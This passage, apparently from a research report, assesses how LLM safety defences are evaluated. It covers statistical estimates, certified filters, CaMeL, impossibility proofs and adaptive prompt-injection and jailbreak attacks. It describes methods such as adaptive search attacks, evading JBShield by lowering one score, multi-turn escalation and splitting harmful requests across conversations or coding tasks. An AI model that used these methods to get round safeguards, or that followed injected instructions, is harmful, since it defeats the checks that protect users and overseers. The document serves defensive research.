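Another approach is to estimate how often something entirely new will turn up. Ecologists do this when they want to know how many species a survey has missed. Their standard tool is the Good-Turing estimator, which Alan Turing developed while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War. If *f*₁ is the number of kinds that appear exactly once among *n* observations, the estimated chance that the next observation is of a new kind is

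*f*₁ / *n*.

The reason is that an observation whose kind appears nowhere else in the sample would have been a discovery had it come last. The share of such observations is exactly *f*₁/*n*.

Marcel Böhme brought the estimator to software testing in *STADS* (2018). He applied it to fuzzing, in which a program feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to software to find errors. Each kind of behaviour by the software counts as a species. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that if no input has caused an error so far, the Good-Turing estimate gives an upper bound on the chance that the next input will, because an error would be a new species. If a fuzzer has run 10,000 inputs without an error and 20 kinds of behaviour have appeared once each, the estimate is 0.2%.

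However, this applies only to the next input from the same fuzzer. A human attacker can read the code, find an input that the fuzzer would produce once in a billion tries, and send it on the first try.

A fixed benchmark can produce an absurd estimate. The fraud benchmark described earlier applies each of five jailbreaks to 400 requests. No jailbreak appears exactly once, so *f*₁ is zero, and so is the estimated chance of meeting a new jailbreak. That estimate is correct only if attackers take their jailbreaks from the benchmark.

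The estimator is better suited to a log of real attacks. If 30 methods appear exactly once each in a log of 1,000 attacks, about 3% of the next attempts should use a method that isn't in the log. But a log omits attacks that nobody detected, and a developer who blocks the common methods gives attackers a reason to look for new ones. The estimate is therefore likely to be too low just after a defence improves, which is when a developer most wants to use it.

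### Proofs about a defined set of attacks

A mathematical proof can cover attacks that nobody has tried, as long as researchers first define exactly which attacks it covers. They developed this approach for image classifiers, where an attacker changes a picture slightly to make the classifier mislabel it.

Randomized smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues described in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. If one answer wins by a wide margin, a small change to the original can't overturn the vote. When the winning answer has a probability of at least *p*, where *p* is above one half, the vote is safe against any change smaller than

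*R* = σ Φ⁻¹(*p*),

where σ is the amount of noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. With σ at 0.5 and *p* at 99%, *R* is about 1.16. The system has to estimate *p* from a sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with high probability and not with certainty.

Guarantees against larger changes require more noise, which makes the classifier less accurate. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) lists results for Cohen and colleagues' models on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each figure below is the share of test pictures that a model labelled correctly and could certify against changes of the stated size.

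| Noise (σ) | Size 0 | Size 0.5 | Size 1.0 | Size 2.0 | Size 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 19% | 12% |

These changes are tiny. A typical input picture has about 150,000 pixel values, and a change of size 1.0 spread evenly across them would alter each by less than 0.3% of its range. Rotating the picture or putting a sticker on the object can easily make a larger change.

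An attacker trying to jailbreak a chatbot doesn't need to keep changes small, so *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) certifies a defence against added text instead. The method, erase-and-check, uses a filter that labels prompts as harmful or safe. To undo additions like GCG's, erase-and-check removes tokens (words or pieces of words) from the end of the prompt one at a time, up to a limit *d*, and runs the filter on each shortened version. It blocks the prompt if the filter labels any of them harmful.

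If an attacker adds no more than *d* tokens to the end of a request, one of the shortened versions that erase-and-check tests is the original request. So if the filter catches the original, erase-and-check catches the attack, whichever tokens the attacker chose. The filter's detection rate on plain harmful requests is therefore a guaranteed minimum for attacks of this kind. With the language model Llama 2 as the filter, that minimum was 92% on AdvBench. With *d* set to 20, the system also correctly passed 97% of harmless prompts.

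The number of checks depends on where the attacker may add text. If the attacker can add tokens only at the end, a limit of 20 means 21 checks. If the added tokens can be anywhere, the system has to check every combination of removals, which means more than 60,000 versions of a 20-token prompt with up to six tokens removed. Even with a small, fast filter, the average time per harmless prompt in Kumar and colleagues' test rose from 0.01 seconds with no removals to 28 seconds with up to six.

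The certificate still depends on a benchmark score. The smaller filter caught all 120 of its AdvBench test prompts, which gave a certified rate of 100%. But by the 3/*n* rule, that result is compatible with a miss rate of 2.5%, even if the prompts are a fair sample of what attackers ask for. The proof also covers only added text. Removing words from a reworded request doesn't restore the original, so erase-and-check offers no guarantee against the rewriting that worked so well for Golchin and Wetter.

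### Protection by design

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, protects AI agents from prompt injection without having to recognise attacks. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on it, one language model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short program, without reading emails, web pages or other outside material. A second model reads the outside material and extracts what the plan needs, such as a date or a summary, but can't use any tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then carries out the plan. It labels each extracted value with its source and who may read it, and can check those labels against a security policy before it lets the agent act.

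Say a user asks the agent to send a summary of some meeting notes to a colleague, and the notes contain a hidden instruction to send the user's passwords to a stranger. The planning model never reads the notes, so it can't add a step for the passwords, however the attacker words the instruction. This is a much broader guarantee than a test run could give, even if every attack in it failed.

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, call this control flow integrity, which means that outside material can't change which actions the plan contains. They distinguish it from data flow security. The hidden text could still distort the summary or, if the plan takes the colleague's address from the notes, supply a false one. Security policies can block some of these attacks, but they work best when each tool has a clear meaning, like "send email". Foerster and colleagues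 adapted the design to agents that operate a computer by viewing and clicking on the screen, where a click could do almost anything. They found that a fake cookie notice could steer the agent onto a branch already in its plan and then to a malicious website. The adapted design also kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models on a test of computer tasks.

A user's request can also remove the boundary between trusted and untrusted text. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL with its policies switched off, and two attacks unexpectedly succeeded on a task in which the user told the agent to follow the instructions in a file. The agent wrote a plan that could carry out whatever the file contained. Many other attacks also succeeded without the policies, including 138 of 141 in one category with one model.

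The guarantee doesn't automatically extend to several agents working together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL with no extra policies. One agent fetched information about job applicants from a database that contained a hidden instruction. A coordinating agent then passed a summary to a third agent, whose job was to send messages. The third agent treated everything from the coordinator, including the hidden instruction, as its user's request, and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

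On a benchmark that Peters-Gill and colleagues made for multi-agent systems, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection and 0.2% of the time with CaMeL on each agent. The team had already built an attack that defeats this protection, but a buyer might reasonably take the 0.2% as a sign that it carried over to multi-agent systems. With the team's own fix, which sends trusted instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels, the rate was 0.0%.

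Reports disagree on how much CaMeL reduces an agent's usefulness. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says it performs tasks on AgentDojo about as well as an unprotected agent. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defence, reran CaMeL on the same suite and found that none of 629 attacks succeeded, but that the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the rival. This may understate CaMeL's usefulness, because researchers have little incentive to get the best out of a competitor's system and these had to adapt its code for the comparison. But the reruns for *The LLMbda Calculus* also found that usefulness collapsed with the policies switched on. CaMeL's extra model calls also cost money. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured about 2.8 times as much input text and 2.7 times as much output as for an undefended agent on a typical task. Peters-Gill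 and colleagues found that their own version reduced usefulness less with more capable models, so the loss may shrink as models improve.

There is some evidence that defences that restrict what an agent may do work better than others when attackers adapt. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences with attacks that a language model kept rewriting in response to the results. Fixed benchmarks had often made the defences look much better than they were, but some of the restrictive ones still gave protection.

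CaMeL has a more basic limit against misuse because it treats the user's own request as trustworthy. It is designed to protect an honest user from other people's instructions, so it gives no protection when a fraudster asks for a scam letter. The developer then has to fall back on refusals, filters and monitoring.

### What the impossibility results rule out

Two groups of researchers have argued that filters can never give a complete guarantee against such a user. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) start with filters that try to block code according to what it does. Rice's theorem, a classic result in computer science, states that no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Any such filter will therefore make mistakes on some programs. Glukhov and colleagues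 acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, but they cite virus detection as evidence that the problem is hard in practice too.

The argument about output filters does apply to texts of limited length. Suppose that a model can encode its answer in any reversible way the user specifies, and that the filter checks only the answer. For any forbidden text and any permitted one, some code turns the first into the second. The filter can't tell whether the user knows that code, so it must either block every answer or let some forbidden content through.

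They add that users can request the parts of a harmful project in separate conversations and assemble them afterwards, which other researchers call a decomposition attack. Each part can be harmless by itself, so even a filter that classifies every answer correctly would allow them all.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, reach a related conclusion about filters on prompts, using cryptography. They rely on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. In the version they use, the solver has to compute

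*r*^(2ᵗ) mod *n*,

where *n* is the product of two large prime numbers. Whoever chose the primes can take a shortcut. Anybody else has to square a number *t* times in a row, and as far as cryptographers know, extra computers don't speed this up.

The attacker encrypts a harmful request so that reading it requires solving a puzzle, then hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in an innocent-looking prompt. A program that writes prompts chooses many words at random, and the attacker can replace those random choices with coded data. The target model recovers the data, solves the puzzle and carries out the request. A filter that runs much faster than the model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle and can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one. Ball and colleagues use a similar construction to show that a model can produce harmful outputs that even a filter with more computing time than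 the model can't identify.

The paper proves that a model can exist that looks for hidden puzzles in its prompts and obeys what it finds. It doesn't prove that any commercial chatbot does this, and it admits that its model "may exhibit contrived behavior". In its defense, it argues that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks, and cites the theft of more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum network in 2016. That is a fair reason not to dismiss the result. But the paper's conclusion that external filters can't make AI safe goes further than its theorems do for any particular system. A developer can check whether its own model behaves in this way, and the main theorem about prompts doesn't cover a filter with as much computing power as the model.

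The results in *LLM Censorship* have limits too. The argument about encoded answers doesn't apply to a filter that also checks the user's prompt, where the request for a code might be visible, and Glukhov and colleagues didn't study methods that examine the model's internal workings. The argument also assumes that the model can encode its answer correctly, which was a stronger assumption in 2023 than it is now that many models can run code. Decomposition works only if the attacker knows which parts to ask for and how to fit them together, so someone who asks for a forbidden text one letter at a time must already have it.

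None of these proofs gives a success rate for attackers. The theorems would still hold if a filter stopped 99% of the people who tried to get past it and each of the rest needed a week of work to succeed. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating misuse as a security problem, with access controls and user monitoring to limit the damage when a filter fails.

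## What happens when attackers tune their methods to a defence that passed?

Proofs can establish that a filter has gaps, but finding out how hard those gaps are to reach takes experiments. Researchers ran many such experiments on image classifiers before chatbots became common. One team would publish a defence against doctored pictures that had done well against the attacks of the day, and another team would study it, write an attack for it and break it. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner got past ten methods for detecting doctored pictures. Athalye and colleagues broke more published defences in 2018, as did Tramèr and colleagues in 2020. The attacks were often variations on simple, well-known methods.

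Researchers learned from that history to test each defence with attacks designed for it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that people who build defences for language models have mostly stopped doing this, and instead reuse a stored set of old attacks or run a standard attack program, such as GCG, without adapting it to the defence.

### Twelve defences and one loop

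The group, which included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose 12 existing defences of four kinds:

- **Prompting:** Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO add markers or instructions to what the model reads.
- **Training:** Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- **Filtering:** Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor use a separate detector to flag suspicious text.
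- **Secret knowledge:** Data Sentinel and MELON run a hidden check. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same action again, the instruction probably came from the outside material.

Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attack, which all follow the same loop. The attacker proposes an input, scores the result, selects the most promising attempts and updates its approach before trying again. Gradient-based attacks, which need the model's internal parameters as GCG does, are still unreliable on language models, so the team used one only against RPO. For the reinforcement-learning attack, the team trained an attacking model to favour whatever had scored well. In the search attack, one language model rewrote earlier attempts and another rated the results from 1 to 10, for up to 800 queries. In the fourth attack, more than 500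 people competed for $20,000 in prizes.

For each defence, the team used the attack it thought most likely to work. A real attacker would do the same, but the results can't be used to rank the defences because the attacks differed. The team also checked the successful attacks by hand, because the automated attackers sometimes found ways to score highly without achieving anything.

Original evaluations of most of the 12 defences reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported an attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, the suite of agent tasks that CAISI used. Nasr and colleagues measured 5% when they reran a fixed attack and 96% with the search attack. On HarmBench's requests, the reinforcement-learning attack succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% of the time against Circuit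 Breakers.

The next table gives success rates on AgentDojo for two models, first with the suite's standard fixed attack and then with the search attack.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
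| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence. A developer who added PromptGuard to that model would therefore see a perfect score on the fixed test, even though the filter made no difference to the search attack.

PIGuard resisted attacks best among the filters on Gemini, at 71%, but with it on, the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without a defence. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the filters would still show small signs of resistance if developers tuned them to raise an acceptable number of false alarms.

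The results for GPT-5 Mini are less one-sided than the headline result. Spotlighting, which did almost nothing for Gemini, cut the search attack's success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. Nasr and colleagues believe a bigger budget would raise the rates on this model too, but they didn't test this.

### People and programs

The human contestants and the search attack had 29 scenarios in common. At least one person succeeded in each scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This compares a group of people with a single run of a program, so it overstates the gap between one person and one program. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two.

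The same contest shows that how well a defence appears to work depends on what testers count. In one challenge with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions worked without a defence and 0.4% worked with MELON. A benchmark that stored and replayed all those submissions would give MELON an excellent score. Yet contestants beat MELON without being told which defence, if any, they faced.

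For image classifiers, programs that needed little computing power found attacks far better than any person could, so a program's failure was some evidence that a defence was robust. With language models, a program may fail simply because it is a poor attacker. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a training method against prompt injection, reports testing its models with an adaptive attack program called PISmith. For most combinations of model and defence, no attempt earned any reward, so the program had nothing to learn from and couldn't improve. The paper doesn't count this as evidence that the defence is robust, and claims only that it resists fixed attacks.

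### Attacks that carry over to new tasks

An attack tuned to one defence might not matter if it worked only on the tasks the attacker had practised on. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute tested for this in the exercise mentioned earlier.

The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had resisted older hijacking attacks much better than its predecessor. Red-teamers from the two institutes developed new attacks on a random sample of user tasks from AgentDojo's office environment, then tested them on tasks they had set aside. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the best older one. The new attacks also worked in the travel, banking and Slack environments, which the red-teamers hadn't used during development.

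They had therefore found a weakness in the model, not just a set of prompts that happened to work. This makes the effort of finding an attack less of a protection than it seems, because an attacker can do the work once and reuse the result on many victims, or sell it.

### Fixed and adaptive scores in 2026

Other teams have found the same pattern. According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), Zhan and colleagues bypassed eight defences against prompt injection in 2025, with success rates above 50% for all of them. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the most successful fixed attack on each defence with the most successful adaptive one. On one small model, Qwen3-4B, the average success rate across the defences was 21.7% for the fixed attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive attacks.

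That comparison isn't like for like. The fixed attacks ran on 420 cases. The adaptive attacks cost much more to run, so the team used 40 cases, chosen because the undefended model was vulnerable in them. Some of the rise could come from that choice. The averages over all the attacks of each type help to separate the two effects:

| Defence on Qwen3-4B | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
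| None | 33.3% | 32.1% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% |
| PromptGuard | 10.3% | 27.9% |
| MELON | 3.9% | 20.8% |
| MetaSecAlign | 3.5% | 12.5% |

The undefended model did about equally well in both tests, so the adaptive test wasn't much harder overall. But PIGuard stopped nine-tenths of the fixed attacks that would otherwise have worked and, on average, none of the adaptive ones.

These results also disagree with those of Nasr and colleagues. PIGuard was the best filter in their table but the worst defence in this one, and the figure for MetaSecAlign was 96% in their study but averaged 12.5% here. The two teams used different models and attackers. Ulurmak and Kurban conclude from their survey that nobody can rank defences in general, because studies give attackers different access and budgets.

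The strength of the attacker matters even when everything else stays the same. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of recent Gemini models at Google DeepMind. Fewer than 1% of the attacks reused from a large public contest succeeded against these models. The team then wrote 100 new scenarios and assigned 16 AI agents to each. Each agent had 20 tries, could see the best attempts so far and could leave notes for the others.

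With three versions of Gemini Flash as attackers, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in all 100 scenarios through the first 150 queries. With Argon itself as the attacker, it resisted in 87, and in only 66 once the agents had used their full budget of 320 queries. A developer who had tested Argon only with the weaker attackers would have seen only clean results, even though the test was adaptive.

Attackers also did better when they could save a strategy that had worked and reuse it in later scenarios. When Argon attacked the older Gemini 3.8 Flash, the target resisted within 150 queries in 35% of scenarios if every search started from scratch, and in 5% if the attackers could reuse strategies.

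Kurakin and colleagues switched off Google's external filters for these tests, and the attacker's goal was always harmless, such as making the agent log some health data during a tutoring task. They chose harmless goals to test whether a model obeys strangers, separately from whether it recognises danger. A model might be more careful about a goal that looks harmful. In a smaller test on AgentDojo, with the filters on and a weaker attacker limited to about 25 queries, the attack succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios. The headline numbers therefore reflect the model's security more than that of the product Google sells.

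Results on jailbreaks are similar. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that safety training had largely stopped fixed disguises, such as encoding a request or splitting it up, and that both models were most vulnerable to TAP, which rewords requests adaptively.

### A defence broken and rebuilt

The history of a defence called JBShield shows what a developer's own adaptive test can miss. JBShield examines a model's internal activity while it reads a prompt, and computes two scores. One, *s*ₜ, measures how strongly the activity suggests a harmful subject, and the other, *s*ⱼ, how strongly it suggests a jailbreak. It flags the prompt only if both scores reach their thresholds:

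*s*ₜ ≥ *T*ₜ and *s*ⱼ ≥ *T*ⱼ.

JBShield's developers reported a 0% success rate for versions of GCG, including ones they had altered to evade the defence. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, attacked it with full access to the model and the defence. Their first attack, which only weakened the model's tendency to refuse, succeeded 6.1% of the time in its main test. JBShield flags a prompt only when its harmful-subject score and its jailbreak score both cross their thresholds, so an attacker has to lower only one. Their final attack weakened refusal and lowered the harmful-subject score together. The jailbreak score still crossed its threshold every time, but that alone could not trigger the detector. The attack found a candidate prompt for 88 of 100 requests, and 53.4% of those candidates got past the detector and obtained a harmful answer. When JBShield also adjusted the model's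 internal activity to steer it back towards safe answers, the figure was 30.7%.

Derya and Sunar then built a replacement, RTV, that takes 15 measurements from three layers of the model and five positions in the text. It calculates how far these measurements, *f*, lie from those of ordinary prompts, using the Mahalanobis distance

*d* = √((*f* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f* − μ)).

Here μ is the average for ordinary prompts, and Σ records how much the measurements vary and how they vary together. RTV computes this distance from plain harmless prompts and from plain harmful ones. It flags anything too far from both, so an attacker can no longer escape detection by lowering one score.

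RTV caught all 164 of the prompts the team had made to beat JBShield. The team then designed new attacks on RTV itself, again with full access. The best of these succeeded 7% of the time and needed 13 times as many steps on average. This is a much better test than replaying the old attack, but Derya and Sunar were testing their own defence, as JBShield's developers had. They also capped each search at 600 steps and used only one model. RTV did worse than JBShield on some older attacks. It caught 58% of the prompts from PAIR, a program that writes jailbreaks in fluent language, while JBShield caught 77%. An attacker facing RTV might therefore do better by switching from GCG to another method than by improving GCG.

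### Why training on known attacks generalises poorly

Training a model on attacks does not always teach it to resist attacks in general. HarmBench's R2D2, for example, resisted GCG almost completely but hardly resisted TAP, and He and colleagues offer two explanations.

The first is that most defences check whether a piece of text looks like an attack, and the attacker controls how the text looks. The same malicious instruction can appear as an urgent notice, a passing remark or a step in the user's own task. A detector trained to spot commands may miss all of these. The attacker can't change the user's original request, so He and colleagues suggest checking whether the agent's next action follows from that request.

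The second explanation is that attack programs tend to repeat themselves. A program rewarded for every success keeps producing variations on the first trick that works. In a pilot experiment, He and colleagues added such a program's attacks to the training data for Qwen3-4B and found that the attacks clustered around two templates. The training reduced the average success rate of five unfamiliar kinds of fixed attack from 33.3% to 19.6%. But the success rate of one of the five rose from 25.7% to 30.7%, and an adaptive search still succeeded 40% of the time.

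They designed their own defence, RETA, to fix both problems. During training, the attacking program earns an extra reward for strategies that earlier attacks don't already cover, and the model learns to reason about whether each action serves the user's request. The hardest adaptive attack succeeded in 50% of cases against a version trained only on fixed attacks, 17.5% against one trained on the more varied attacks, and 7.5% against the full system.

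The 7.5% rate represents three successful attacks in 40 test cases. Across all six adaptive attacks, RETA failed in 7 of 240 trials on Qwen3-4B, or 2.9%. These are good results, but they come from RETA's developers, and both target models were small. In some of the failures, the model correctly wrote that an instruction was untrustworthy but still followed it.

In work on image classifiers, training on a stored set of doctored pictures failed against new ones. Training did protect the classifier when a program searched for new attacks on its current version, but only against the kind of change the program was allowed to make. As with the certified defences described earlier, no such set of allowed changes covers everything a person might write to a chatbot.

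### Were the attackers unrealistically strong?

Nasr and colleagues assumed attackers with large computing resources, and they didn't report how much money or time each break took. A sceptic could say this proves little, because any defence will fall to an attacker with unlimited time. They reply that they wanted to know whether the defences work, not how hard they are to break. Cryptographers also assume a powerful attacker who knows the system, and they still count a code as secure if breaking it would take longer than the age of the universe, but not if it would take a day on a cluster of ordinary chips.

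This is a fair standard for calling a defence secure, but a developer may only want to claim that it stops people with limited means. That claim depends on how much effort an attack takes. In the paper, when the search attack succeeded on AgentDojo, it typically needed between 13 and 110 queries, depending on the model and defence, and it gained little after 100 to 200. The fraudster imagined earlier, with one account and a week to spare, could send that many messages by hand.

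It is less clear whether the fraudster could write the right messages. The search attack used a leading model to write its attempts, and against the filters it received the detector's confidence score after each one, which a customer wouldn't normally see. The reinforcement-learning attack required training a model that had no safety training of its own. None of the attackers risked losing an account. But secrecy about the defence gave limited protection. Against MELON on the model Llama 3.3, the search succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of how MELON works and 95% with it.

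A second objection is that most of the targets were research defences tested one at a time, while companies use several layers. This is mostly true, although Model Armor is a commercial product. Nasr and colleagues say their attacks still worked against several safeguards combined, but their figures show that combining can help. The search succeeded 96% of the time against MetaSecAlign alone and 64% with PIGuard in front of it, which is an improvement but still a poor defence. The researchers didn't test account monitoring or bans.

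They also left out designs like CaMeL, because their attacks can't succeed against it in most of the scenarios they chose. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) warns against reading too much into this. Most of the headline scores for defences of that type also come from fixed benchmarks. Some developers have attacked their own designs, but the field still has no standard independent test that adapts to these defences.

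Some simple safeguards survive adaptive attacks. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 such attacks on nine set-ups in which a model had secrets to protect. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but ordinary program code that checked each reply before the user saw it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This case is unusually favourable for a filter because the developer knows exactly which secret to block, whereas nobody can list in advance every reply that would help a fraudster.

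A filter that fails against a determined attacker can still be worth having. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks, and PIGuard reduced the fixed attack's success rate on Gemini from 30% to zero. If most people who misuse a system only copy attacks they find online, such a filter could prevent a lot of harm.

How much a defence prevents depends on which attacks people copy. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3, a filter from Meta, reduced the success rate of one adaptive jailbreak program on HarmBench from 50% to 39.9%, and of another from 98% to 97.9%. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) tested its own detector against an existing attack program that had not been tuned to evade it. The program succeeded on 49 of 50 requests with one model and 47 of 50 with another, and the detector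 flagged none of them. A casual attacker could download and use such a program without understanding the defence or knowing that it exists.

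## What happens when attackers switch to a route the test leaves out?

Besides rewording an attack until it beats a particular defence, an attacker who only wants the result can draw the request out over a conversation, split it into harmless-looking parts, take it to a different model, or alter a model on their own computer. Researchers have measured the effects of drawn-out conversations and split requests in controlled experiments. Much of the evidence about switching models comes from cases where AI companies caught the attackers.

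### From one message to a conversation

Switching from single messages to conversations can greatly change the attack success rate against a model, though not always in the attacker's favour. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) tested 15 commercial models with both kinds of attack. Each model received 2,006 single messages. There were 1,456 conversations in all, containing 6,986 attacks, and the attacker could react to each reply. Some attackers adopted a persona, some reframed a request after a refusal, and others escalated gradually. The table gives the attack success rates for seven of the models.

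| Model | Single messages | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 look almost equally safe on single messages, but in conversations, attacks succeeded more than twice as often on GPT-5.4 as on Claude Opus 4.5. The two Grok rows are for the same model with one setting changed, so a result may not carry over even when only the settings differ.

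All three Amazon Nova models did better in conversations than on single messages. Nova 2 Lite was the fourth-worst of the 15 models on single messages and the best in conversations. Conley and Chang don't explain this, but the Nova models may be unusually weak against ready-made jailbreak templates, which featured heavily in the single messages. One template, called Imposter AI, succeeded 37.5% of the time across all the models. A single-message score can underestimate or overestimate how well a model resists attacks in conversation. Eight of the 15 models had a gap of more than 15 percentage points between the two tests, five in one direction and three in the other.

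The study doesn't isolate the effect of conversation. Conley and Chang don't appear to have run each request in both forms, so some of the gap may come from different requests. They chose many of the prompts because they were hard to resist, and tested the models without the filters that a finished product might have. They relied on success labels from an existing Cisco dataset and didn't recheck them. However, the conversation figures are rates per attack, and a typical conversation contained almost five attacks, so the share of conversations in which the attacker succeeded at least once could be higher than the table suggests.

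Both researchers work at Cisco, which sells a security product called AI Defense. In announcing the study, Cisco concluded that protection has to move outside the model, where such products operate. It also cited an earlier Cisco study of eight open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, in which attacks succeeded two to ten times as often in conversations as in single messages. That result supports the general pattern but isn't independent evidence.

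Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports a smaller gap in the same direction for the company's own models. On 600 prompts about elections, half of them harmful and half legitimate, Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time. In simulated conversations that followed the step-by-step tactics of an influence operation, the figures were 94% and 90%.

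By the 3/*n* rule, no failures on 300 harmful prompts supports the claim that Opus 4.7 fails on fewer than 1% of such prompts. That claim can be true even though the model failed in 6% of the conversations. The conversations also involved a more specific kind of misuse, with fake personas and coordinated posting, so their length may explain only part of the difference. Anthropic adds that monitoring and standing instructions add protection once the models are in use.

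### From one request to many harmless-looking parts

A filter can still read the whole attack when it takes place in one conversation, but a decomposition attack can spread the parts over separate conversations. Brown and colleagues give the example of a man who set off a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. He asked ChatGPT separate questions about explosive targets, ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, rather than asking how to build a bomb.

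To measure how much splitting helps, Brown and colleagues needed questions that a well-guarded model would refuse and that a weak, unguarded model couldn't answer. Otherwise, the attacker would have no reason to involve the guarded model. They define the uplift on a set of tasks *T* as

Δ(*T*) = *r*ₐₜₜₐcₖ(*T*) − *r*_weak(*T*),

where the first term is the share of tasks that the attacker completes with the guarded model's help, and the second is the share that the weak model completes by itself.

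GPT-4.1 rewrote questions from WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, to make them more harmful and more difficult. A rewritten question was kept only if three capable models agreed on the answer, Claude models refused it, and weak models got it wrong in at least four of five runs. Of 4,800 candidates, only 50 biology questions remained.

Their attack builds on a method that Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt published in 2024. A weak model controlled by the attacker splits a harmful question into parts that look innocent. The guarded model answers the parts without seeing the original question, and the weak model uses those answers to answer the original question. The next table compares this attack with four jailbreak methods. Each figure is the share of the 50 questions that the attacker got right.

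| Guarded model | Asked directly | Best of four jailbreaks | Split into parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

Splitting had its largest advantage against GPT-5, which resisted jailbreaks best. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered most of the questions without any trick, a jailbreak worked better than splitting. So if a developer trains a model until jailbreaks rarely work, splitting may become the attacker's best option, and a jailbreak benchmark would show the improved resistance to jailbreaks but miss the remaining risk from splitting.

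The 50.6% for GPT-5 is less dramatic than it looks. If the multiple-choice questions have four options each, as WMDP's do, guessing would get about 25% right, so the uplift is closer to 25 percentage points than to 50. There are also only 50 questions, and the "correct" answers are just the ones three models agreed on.

An attacker can also spread a harmful request over the steps of a larger job. Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Refused in Chat, Written in Code*, tested this on GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, with four models from Anthropic and Google. They used 204 requests from HarmBench, AdvBench and Hammurabi's Code, a collection of harmful programming tasks. When they typed the requests into the chat window, 8 of 816 attempts succeeded. When they worked the same requests into the ordinary-looking steps of a software project, all 816 attempts succeeded, and the assistant wrote the harmful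 answers into the project's files. The first harmful answers appeared after about six exchanges.

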